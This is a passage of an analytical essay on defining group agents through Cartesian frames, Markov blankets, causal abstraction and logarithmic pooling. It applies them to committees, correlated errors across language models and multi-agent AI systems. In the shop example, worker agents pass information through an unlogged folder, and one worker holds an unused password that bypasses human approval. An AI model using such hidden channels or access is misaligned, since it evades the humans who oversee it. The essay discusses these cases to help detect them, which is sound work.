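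When we treat Alice and Bob as a single agent, *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* describes their interaction as deliberation inside that agent, and the only remaining question is what the group decides. "Deliberation" is too strong a word here, because the matrix would be the same if Alice and Bob were strangers.

Garrabrant and colleagues hope that frames will help with an old question in philosophy, whether a group can be irrational when its members are rational, or the reverse. Social choice theorists usually study how to combine members' rankings of a set of alternatives into a group ranking of the same set. In a frame, the group can have options that no member has, so one could hold the group and its members to the same standard, such as maximising expected utility. Garrabrant and colleagues also ask how far members' values can depart from the group's before the group stops acting successfully.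 Both questions require adding utilities to frames, which they expect to be easier than adding the missing probabilities.

### Fitting a model to the whole

The free energy principle has the opposite problem, because it attributes a generative model to every whole that maintains a Markov blanket. In active inference, the theory's account of perception and action, this model includes the agent's preferences, written as expectations about what it will sense. So the button team has beliefs and aims by default. Attributing them to the team is informative only if the model predicts what the team will do.

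Researchers have rarely checked whether the whole has aims and beliefs of its own. They write the members' generative models themselves, as with the simulated cells that share one model, but the group's model is a by-product that they would have to reconstruct. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) identifies one main exception in earlier work. Conor Heins and others derived a group-level model for spin glasses, which are networks of two-valued units that pull one another in conflicting directions. That derivation covers a rather special system and doesn't connect the group directly to an environment.

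Waade and colleagues study a group the way a psychologist studies a person, by recording its choices and fitting a model to them. The group plays a gambling machine with three arms. One arm gives the preferred outcome 80% of the time, and the others give it 20%. A sensory agent passes each outcome to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents, which each vote for an arm. An active agent then picks each arm with a probability equal to that arm's share of the votes. The sensory agent's observations and the active agent's choices form the group's Markov blanket.

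The internal agents already know the odds, so they have nothing to learn. They can differ only in their preferences and in α, the precision of their actions. Each agent's planning gives every arm a probability, and if α is 1, the agent chooses each arm with that probability. If α is 0, it is equally likely to choose any arm, and if α is large, it nearly always chooses the arm its planning favours.

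To find the group's α, Waade and colleagues assume that the whole group is one agent of the same kind as its members. They use a sampling method to estimate which values of α best explain the record of outcomes and choices. They first tested this on single agents whose α they knew, and the estimates were accurate for α up to about 1. Above that, behaviour is almost deterministic, so raising α further makes no visible difference. They therefore gave the members values between 0 and 1.

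| What the simulation varied | The group's α |
|---|---|
| Nothing: all members have the same α | equal to the members' α |
| Members differ in α | rises with the members' average, but more slowly |
| The arm with the most votes always wins | rises much faster than the average |
| Members prefer different outcomes | much lower |

The match in the first row is expected because a proportional vote among identical agents reproduces their choice probabilities. Waade and colleagues suggest that the second row rises more slowly because their sampling gave most members an α below the average, and because differences between high values hardly affect behaviour. To illustrate the second effect, suppose planning gives the best of three arms 98% and the others 1% each. A member with α = 1 votes for the best arm 98% of the time, and one with α = 0 does so a third of the time. Together they choose it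 about 66% of the time, as would a single agent with α = 0.29, although their average α is 0.5.

The majority rule makes the group more precise than its members because individual errors rarely add up to a majority. If 100 voters lean modestly towards the best arm, the group chooses it almost every time. This difference between the group and its members is real, and it comes from the voting rule, which appears in no member's model.

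The last row is harder to interpret because the fitted model has the usual preference built in and can represent disagreement only as noise. Waade and colleagues point out that an agent with no preference between the outcomes would behave just like one with a very low α. We therefore can't tell from a low estimate whether a divided committee has an aim and pursues it badly or has no aim at all.

The fitting procedure returns some value of α for any record of choices, so a fitted value is no evidence that the group is an agent. Evidence would require the one-agent model to predict new choices better than a rival model, such as one in which the group has fixed habits and no preferences. Waade and colleagues did not compare models because they had built a group they knew the model would suit. They do say that a group need not have a suitable model of its surroundings, so their method could in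 principle reject a candidate group. They also leave open whether the group's free energy, calculated with its own model, equals the sum of its members' free energies.

This approach fits blankets directly, because it needs a record of inputs and outputs. It can also be added to a frame whose rows are policies. The fitted model would then estimate how likely the group is to follow each policy, without changing which policies are in the frame.

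### A group that responds as one agent

Even a good record of past choices may not reveal an aim. If the manager has always paid Alice and Bob for keeping the lamp lit, we can't tell whether they press for the money or out of habit. To find out, we would have to change what the manager pays for.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, base their definition of a collective agent on such changes. They count a group as one if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. The members need not share intentions or know about one another.

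The definition starts from a causal model with two layers. The lower layer contains ordinary variables, such as whether Alice presses. For each ordinary variable, the upper layer has a mechanism variable that determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism behind a decision is a policy, and policies can depend on other mechanisms. For example, Alice's policy may depend on the pay scheme and on Bob's policy.

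A decision-maker is an agent, relative to a utility function, if its policy is rational for every possible setting of the other mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly count a policy as rational if it is a best response, meaning that no other policy would give a higher expected utility with everything else held fixed. This alone would make everything an agent, since any policy is a best response under a utility function that values all outcomes equally. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour, given the same inputs, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

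To get from members to a group, they look for a simpler model in which one decision replaces several. A map τ translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, and a map ω translates changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the simple ones. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change y that ω covers,

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V\* after ω(y)),

where V stands for the detailed variables and V\* for the simple ones. So it makes no difference whether we change the detailed model and then summarise the result, or summarise the change and apply it to the simple model. If the merged decision in the simple model is an agent, the group is a collective agent.

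Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is the actor-critic method in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only aim is to predict accurately. The actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither aims at the reward, yet the system as a whole seems to. Zachary Kenton and others had modelled the system as one agent without arguing that this was legitimate, and Jørgensen and colleagues supply the argument. An accurate critic's prediction for an action equals that action's expected reward, so the actor always chooses what a single reward-maximiser would choose, however we change the rewards or the effects of the actions. But the one-agent model leaves out the critic, so it doesn't cover what happens if someone tampers with the critic's predictions.

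Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, would probably judge this case differently. In his logic, a group brings something about if its members successfully help one another towards it. One member helps another by ensuring that the other's attempt to achieve the result succeeds. Three people lift a piano together if all three try, and each ensures that the piano rises if the other two try. The group doesn't have to be aware of its goal, but some of its members must be trying to achieve it. If neither the actor nor the critic is trying to increase the reward, they do not bring about the increase as a group. Troquard's rule also excludes idle members such as the moon, which frames allow, because every member has to give or receive help.

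Sharing a goal is not enough for Jørgensen and colleagues either. In one of their examples, which Alice and Bob can act out, two agents receive the same payment:

| Pay to each | Bob presses | Bob refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | 2 | 0 |
| Alice refrains | 0 | 1 |

If either Alice or Bob refrains, the other does best by refraining too, so they can get stuck with a payment of 1. A single agent that chose for both would press with both fingers and collect 2. The detailed model allows two outcomes and the simple model allows only one, so the pair is not a collective agent under best response. It becomes one if each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to the choice. Whether there is a collective agent therefore depends on how the members reason, which their frames do not represent.

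The ordinary button has a similar weakness. Suppose the manager pays Alice and Bob only if it stays up. If both are pressing it, neither gains by stopping alone, because the other still holds it down. Pressing is therefore a best response for each of them, and the button may stay down even though both want it up and the team controls it in Garrabrant's sense.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if every member keeps the same policy whatever happens to the other mechanisms, and the simple model preserves every distinction in what the group's decision responds to. The reason is that nothing in such a group's behaviour adapts. This distinguishes the team from a pair of strangers who press the same button out of fixed habit, since only the team changes what it does when the manager starts to pay for darkness.

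The condition about distinctions is necessary. Suppose the strangers press when a screen is red and never when it is blue, but the simple model records only whether the screen is on. If someone makes red more common, the strangers will press more often when "the screen is on", as if they had adapted, even though their policy hasn't changed. A policy can also be fixed today because past rewards shaped it, so the verdict may depend on how much of its history the model includes. The framework describes settled policies and doesn't cover the learning that leads to them.

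Real groups will rarely match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close a group comes. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen's utility is

U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the total for all five, and a, b and d vary between citizens. They then lowered a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how the votes would change. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 such changes to translate the citizens' new preferences into the country's, and 500 further changes tested it. The baseline predicts that pollution stays where it was.

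| Voting rule | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule uses payments to make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy, then picks the level with the highest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, so under this rule a country is exactly the kind of agent assumed. The remaining 5% error therefore comes from the neural network, and part of the median rule's error may too.

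Under the third rule, a lottery picks one citizen whose wishes decide the matter. Each decision is perfectly rational, but the country has no stable aim from one draw to the next. The lottery also scores worse because it is unpredictable, as the large baseline error shows. The proportional vote in *As One and Many* is also such a lottery, because choosing an arm with probability equal to its share of the votes amounts to picking one voter at random. This did no harm there as long as all the members wanted the same thing.

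One could apply this definition to a frame by adding a utility for each world, a probability for each column, and a rule for which row the group chooses when the utilities or probabilities change. The utilities and probabilities can be written beside the matrix, but the rule is a claim about the group that has to be tested. Applying the definition to a blanket requires a causal model in which the pay scheme can change. A probability distribution is not enough, because two teams can behave identically under today's pay scheme and differently under another. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest factored space models as a possible future setting for their theory, which would bring it closer to Garrabrant's work.

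### Agents as pooled probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, build aims into the definition of an agent. For them an agent is a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, a high probability means both that the agent expects an outcome and that it favours it. A group's distribution is the logarithmic pool of its members' distributions:

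P(o) = (1/Z) · P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ.

The weights β are nonnegative and add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the members' log-probabilities, much as an economist might add up utilities. Many neural networks end with a similar step that adds scores and converts the totals into probabilities.

Suppose Alice gives cake a probability of 0.8 and pie 0.2, while Bob gives each 0.5. With equal weights, cake gets √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.632 and pie gets √(0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.316. These add up to about 0.949, so Alice and Bob as a pair give cake a probability of 0.632 / 0.949 ≈ 0.67. A plain average would give 0.65.

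Lee and colleagues then ask whether a member gains by joining. They score each outcome by the logarithm of the probability that the member gives it, and compare the member's average score under the group's distribution with its average score under its own:

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o).

In the example, Alice loses about 0.27 bits because the pair is less keen on cake than she is. Bob has no preference, so he neither gains nor loses.

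With only two outcomes, two members who disagree can never both gain. The group's figure for cake lies between theirs, so it is a rise for the member with the lower figure and a fall for the other. The member with the lower figure gains only if it favours cake, and the other gains only if it favours pie. These conditions can't both hold, because if the member with the lower figure for cake favours cake, the other must favour it too.

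A third outcome makes mutual gain possible:

| | Cake | Pie | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Bob | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| The pair | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

Alice and Bob both strongly favour cake but disagree about the other options. Pooling lowers the probability of any outcome that one of them dislikes, which leaves more probability for cake, and each of them gains about 0.02 bits. With a plain average, no one can gain unless someone else loses. Lee and colleagues explain that this is because averaging is equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which a member with opposed tastes may end up in charge.

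They also prove that any agent can be split into as many different subagents as we like. When there are two outcomes, an equally weighted pool takes the geometric mean of its members' odds. If Alice's odds on cake are 4 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 1, the pair's are 2 to 1. Members with odds of 8 to 1 and 1 to 2 would give the same result, as would infinitely many other pairs. We can also choose some of the subagents in advance. For example, someone who gives cake a probability of 1% can belong to a pair that gives it 67%, as long as the other member gives it about 99.7%.

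We therefore can't infer from the behaviour of the whole what its parts are, or even how many it has. Lee and colleagues accept that a decomposition need not match anything identifiable inside a neural network. Almost anything can count as a part in this theory. But the requirement that members gain excludes some sets of agents, because no choice of positive weights lets all of their members benefit.

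But a willing member may have unwilling parts. Suppose the Alice who gains from sharing a dessert with Bob is herself an equal pool of two parts. One gives pie about 73% and cake about 8%, and the other gives cake 99.9%. When Alice joins Bob, her pie-loving part scores about 2.3 bits lower than it would if it decided alone. Lee and colleagues prove in general that a member's gain need not reach its parts. The comparison is harsh because this part never decided alone. Most of its loss comes from belonging to Alice, and Bob's arrival adds only 0.1 bits. Even so, a department may gain from a merger that leaves some of its staff worse off, and counting willing departments would not reveal this.

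The theory's main simplification is that one set of numbers represents both beliefs and desires, so it cannot describe someone who expects rain and hates it. Lee and colleagues start with a more general definition that separates the two, then treat them as the same because language models are trained to give high probability to the text they see. This training is a better reason to score such a model by log-probability than to say that the model wants what it predicts.

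One application of the theory is to personas in language models. Suppose training gives more weight to a helpful persona but must keep the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged. Unless another persona on the helpful side loses weight, a hostile one must gain some to offset the increase. This result concerns components of a probability distribution, and it doesn't show that a given model contains such personas.

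A pooled distribution could be used alongside a Cartesian frame if its outcomes are the frame's worlds. It would show which outcomes the pair favours, while the frame would show which ones they can bring about. These may differ, for example if Alice and Bob both favour a lit lamp but unreliable wiring means that no row of their matrix guarantees one. Pooling needs less adjustment to work with blankets, since active inference already treats preferences as probabilities. But all the members must have probabilities for the same outcomes, which is more realistic for two people choosing a dessert than for an animal and its cells. A liver cell's expectations concern the chemicals at its membrane, and someone would have to translate them into expectations about food and shelter before pooling could show what the animal wants.

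## Companies and multi-agent AI systems described both ways

Companies are easier to describe than animals, because job descriptions list what people may do and e-mails contain much of what they tell one another. A small version of Garrabrant and colleagues' corporation example shows why the personal assistant is part of the sales department but not of finance.

### An assistant in the sales department

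Suppose the assistant decides whether to send a customer a quote, a sales rep decides whether to offer a discount, and finance decides whether to grant credit. If the worlds record all three decisions, the sales department has four options, one for each combination of quote and discount. Moving the rep's decision into the environment gives the assistant's frame, so the assistant is a multiplicative subagent of sales. For the same reason, the assistant is a multiplicative subagent of the company, which has eight options. The assistant is not a subagent of finance, because finance would have to be able to choose between "quote" and "no quote" while its environment stayed fixed, and the quote is part of that environment.

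This result holds only if the assistant has some discretion and the worlds are detailed enough to record how she uses it. If the worlds record only whether the company makes a sale on credit, which takes both a quote and credit approval, the assistant and finance have the same matrix, and each is a subagent of the other. If the assistant sends only what the rep tells her to send, she has a single option, which makes her an idle member of every team, including finance.

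A Markov blanket description of the same company starts from messages. The assistant's blanket consists of what she reads, hears, writes and says. The sales department's blanket consists of whatever passes between its staff and everyone else. If we classify messages by who sends and receives them, her notes to the rep are internal states of sales. A request for credit that she sends to finance belongs to both departments' blankets, as an active state of sales and a sensory state of finance, but she herself remains outside finance.

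Unlike the Cartesian frames, the Markov blanket description can be false. If sales staff hear about finance's plans over lunch, the official messages don't screen the two departments from each other, whatever the organisation chart shows.

### Carol's two committees

Now suppose Carol sits on the budget committee with Alice and on the hiring committee with Bob. Each committee can pass its proposal only if both members attend and vote for it. One week, the two meetings are at the same time.

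Alice and Carol, the budget committee, can ensure that the budget passes, and Bob and Carol, the hiring committee, can ensure that the company hires someone. But the three of them can't ensure both, because Carol can attend only one meeting. The budget committee can ensure that she attends its meeting, and the hiring committee can ensure that she doesn't. Two teams with no members in common could never have such conflicting powers, because using both at once would lead to a contradiction. Each committee's frame is correct on its own, but their guarantees can't be added together, because both depend on Carol.

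If the meetings are on different days, we can split Carol's options into a budget vote and a hiring vote and assign one to each committee. The committees then have no member in common, because we treat Carol, who is one person, as a team of two voters.

Carol's memory makes that split harder to carry out with blankets. Suppose Alice tells her in confidence whether there is money for a new post, and both answers are equally likely. Bob always votes to hire, and Carol only if there is money. What Alice knows and what the hiring committee decides then share one bit of information that isn't in the budget committee's minutes. We can restore the independence by putting Carol and her memory on the boundary between the committees. Overlapping blankets would then let her belong to both committees, like the accountant who works for two departments, but Friston's partition would not.

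Putting Carol on the boundary helps only if we know enough about her. Suppose she works late if either Alice or Bob asks her to. As with the button, knowing that she stayed late doesn't screen Alice and Bob off from each other unless we also know who asked.

### A coordinator, two workers and a supervisor

Many AI systems are organised like small departments. *Orchestration Is the Easy Part of an Agent Fleet* (Churchill, 2026) describes Claude Code Projects, which Anthropic launched in beta in September 2026. One long conversation coordinates the work by dividing a goal among separate sessions and reviewing what they produce. A shared context keeps deadlines and decisions.

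Suppose a shop uses a system like this to update the prices on its website. Worker 1 looks up the supplier's new prices and writes them in a shared file. Worker 2 uses the file to draft a web page. The coordinator assigns these tasks and decides whether to submit the draft, with a short summary, to a human supervisor, who approves or rejects it. One morning, the website shows wrong prices.

We can use frames to work out who could have ensured or prevented this, where preventing an outcome means ensuring that it doesn't happen. Each option is a whole policy, as in the translation from blankets to frames. We assume that worker 2 can put any prices in the draft or leave it blank, and that nothing goes live without approval.

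| Agent or team | Could have ensured wrong prices | Could have prevented them |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | no | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes |
| Coordinator | no | yes |
| Supervisor | no | yes |
| All three models | no | yes |
| Worker 2, coordinator and supervisor | yes | yes |

The table shows who had power over the outcome, which can differ from who caused it. Worker 1 could neither ensure nor prevent the outcome, because worker 2 could always change the figures. But worker 1 may still have made the mistake, if it wrote a wrong price in the file and worker 2 copied it unchanged.

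It also makes the supervisor look more powerful than she was. She could have prevented wrong prices, but perhaps only by refusing every update:

| The supervisor | The draft is right | The draft is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | new prices, right | new prices, wrong |
| Refuse | old prices | old prices |

The shop wants her to approve the draft only if it is right. She doesn't have that option if the coordinator's summary reads the same whether the draft is right or wrong. If she can open the draft and check it, she gains that option and also the option to approve only if the draft is wrong, so she observes whether it is right. The shop should find out which of these frames described her situation before blaming her.

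To trace how a wrong price reached the website, we need to know the channels, which a description with blankets lists:

| System | Influence enters through | Influence leaves through |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | its task, the supplier's list | the file |
| Worker 2 | its task, the file | the draft |
| Coordinator | the supervisor's request, the draft | the tasks, the summary |
| All three models | the supervisor's request, the supplier's list | the draft, the summary |

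The file belongs to both workers' blankets, but not to the blanket of the three models together, because it only connects the models to each other. The same goes for the tasks. If we count the supervisor as part of the system, her request and the summary are internal too.

This table is a hypothesis that the shop can test by running the system many times. The shop would predict what worker 2 does next from everything known about it at one moment, including what has reached it through the listed channels. If the list is complete, nothing else in the system should improve that prediction, and Critch's measure of infiltration should be zero.

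### A channel missing from the log

Suppose the supplier quotes prices in euros or pounds with equal probability each day. The file contains only the figures, and worker 2 has to label the page with the right currency. The two workers can't ensure that both the figures and the label are right if they use only the official channels. But worker 1 leaves a note about the currency in a temporary folder that nobody logs, and worker 2 reads the note.

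The label is now always right. We have only an even chance of predicting it from worker 2's log alone, but we can predict it with certainty if we also know which currency worker 1 saw. Infiltration is therefore one bit instead of zero. The shop can infer from this that its list of channels is incomplete, but not where the missing channel is. The blanket around all three models is unaffected, because the folder is inside it.

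A frame based on the official permissions gives no such warning. It lacks the row in which the label follows the currency, so it wrongly implies that the workers can't ensure a correct page. Missing rows make an agent look weaker than it is. A frame can also overstate an agent's power by leaving out columns. Suppose worker 2 still has an old password that lets it edit the live website. The supervisor's frame then needs a column in which wrong prices appear even if she refuses the draft. Worker 2 could have ensured the wrong prices alone, and neither the supervisor nor the coordinator could have prevented them.

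The password is also a problem for the blanket description. If worker 2 never uses it, the logs are the same as if it didn't exist, and infiltration stays at zero however often the shop runs the test. Someone who checks the permissions could find the password and add the missing column to the frame. The shop still needs the statistical test as well, because a frame leaves out any channel that its author doesn't know about.

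### Two copies of one model

Workers can also make the same mistake without exchanging messages. Churchill, whose own company runs a similar system, warns that one out-of-date fact in shared memory can cause the same mistake in ten threads. A reader can trace that shared mistake in the log, since all ten threads read the file containing the fact, but copies of a model can make the same mistake even without a shared file.

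Suppose both workers are copies of one model, and each has to say whether an update is safe to publish. They never communicate but always give the same answer. To someone who doesn't know the model, "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

| Outputs of the two copies | Second copy answers yes | Second copy answers no |
|---|---|---|
| First copy answers yes | half the time | never |
| First copy answers no | never | half the time |

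If we treat the copies as a free team, their frame has four options, two of which never occur. Anyone who sees one output knows the other, so the outputs share one bit of information. The message log is empty, so conditioning on it doesn't reduce the information they share.

We can repair the frame by restricting the team to the two matching options. The restricted team is an additive subagent of the free team, like the driver who gives up the country road, except that here the commitment comes from training. The restricted team lacks the free team's ability to ensure that the answers differ. A shop that adds the second copy to catch the first one's mistakes is relying on that ability.

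After this repair, we can no longer describe the copies as separate members of the team. Separate members would require every option of the first copy to be combined with every option of the second, but two of the four combinations are missing. We could instead let each copy choose for both, but then each would control the joint answer, which two independent agents can't do. It is more natural to treat the copies as making one choice in two places, like Garrabrant's algorithm that runs on many machines. If someone could retrain one copy without the other, the missing combinations would become possible again, so whether to delete them depends on which changes the frame is meant to cover.

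We can repair the blanket by adding the shared training and the question to it. Given the trained model and the question, both answers are fixed, so neither gives further information about the other. This independence is trivial, since a fixed answer is independent of everything. The repair is more useful for real language models, which usually generate their words partly at random. Two runs of one model on one question, with separate random draws, should be independent given the model and the question, and if they aren't, something else connects them.

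Even after the repairs, the frame leaves out how often the team says yes, and the blanket leaves out what the team could do if someone retrained one member. The frame's repair also can only keep or remove an option, so it can miss partial correlation. Suppose two workers agree 90% of the time and each is equally likely to say yes or no. Their answers share about 0.53 bits of information, but all four combinations now occur, so the frame has to keep all four options and looks the same as it would for two independent workers.

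### How often models make the same mistake

Real models are often in this intermediate position. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the public leaderboard Helm, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

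| Leaderboard | Average share of identical wrong answers | Share expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Two closely related Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. The figure was 99.9% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture tended to share more wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared company and architecture. A shop that replaces one of its two copies with another company's model may therefore gain less independence than it expects, especially if both models are accurate.

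The random baseline probably exaggerates how much of this comes from the models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a better baseline, which draws on all the other models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. It also counts every pair of runs in which at least one answer is wrong, which is closer to what the shop needs to know about a checker. Suppose two workers each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. They both miss ten of the same questions, and on six of those they give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' measure puts their overlap at 60% (six of ten), while the broader one puts it at 20% (six of 30).

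*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) takes into account a different bias, a model's tendency to favour certain answer positions. It compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and they gave some of their shared wrong answers consistently when asked repeatedly. The sample is too small to show much more than that models from different companies can confidently agree on a wrong answer.

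Shared errors also limit how much a group can gain by voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weak voters may explain part of the gap, but 15 independent voters who were each right 75% of the time would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time.

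On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. The group could match that accuracy by following whichever member was right, but only if it could observe, in Garrabrant's sense, which member that was.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 separate companies hiring for the same job. Each company picked a language model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some agreement between the rankings is legitimate, since a poor candidate should rank low everywhere. But the companies' choices are linked even if they never communicate, so a blanket around each company would have to account for what their models have in common.

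### The search with 950 agents

The boundaries are harder to draw in Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The post says Claude found the system, in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", which puts the scientists mostly in the agents' environment. But it also describes a new way of doing biology in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process", which makes the scientists members of the team.

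A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, gives more detail. The scientists asked Claude to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and suggested looking for unknown partner genes beside them. Almost 950 agents running Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 hours and narrowed about 3,500 candidates down to 20. A supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA next to one unusual group of enzyme genes. That agent read the sequence directly, noticed a repeating pattern that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and wrote a report for human review. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues use the session transcripts to describe how Claude recognised the repeats.

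Several participants could have prevented the discovery. The supervising agent could have sent nobody, the second agent could have ignored the pattern, and the scientists could have cancelled the search. It is harder to say who could have ensured it. The researchers ran the search ten more times. The agents nearly always found the same group of enzymes but never loaded the neighbouring DNA, so they missed the pattern every time. The most capable models recognised the pattern in at least 90% of tests when the researchers gave them the sequence directly.

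The scientists could therefore have made the discovery much more likely by telling the agents to read the DNA beside every candidate. That still wouldn't count as ensuring it, because some chance of failure would remain. Every agent in all ten reruns also omitted the same step, which shows that using many copies gives little protection against an oversight they all share.

The dispute over credit concerns possible influences on the discovery that the transcripts may not show. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who used Claude during his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work, which he had shared with Claude through his private account, contains essentially the same finding. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says that information about his work may have reached the model through training, or that people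 may have guided the search more than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He thinks the second explanation is more plausible and does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work.

The ten failed reruns count slightly against the first explanation. If training had taught the model where to find the repeats, at least some agents should have looked there. They are less informative about the second, because people chose the enzymes, the database and the hint about partner genes, and this guidance could have shaped every run without mentioning repeats. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein points out in the Scripps News story that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

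A blanket around the 950 agents should therefore include the model's training and the scientists' instructions as well as the messages from the 21-hour search. To test Mestre's first explanation, Anthropic could train two otherwise identical models, one with his material and one without, and compare how often each looks at the right stretch of DNA. Testing the second would require people without the team's expertise to write the instructions for a new search.
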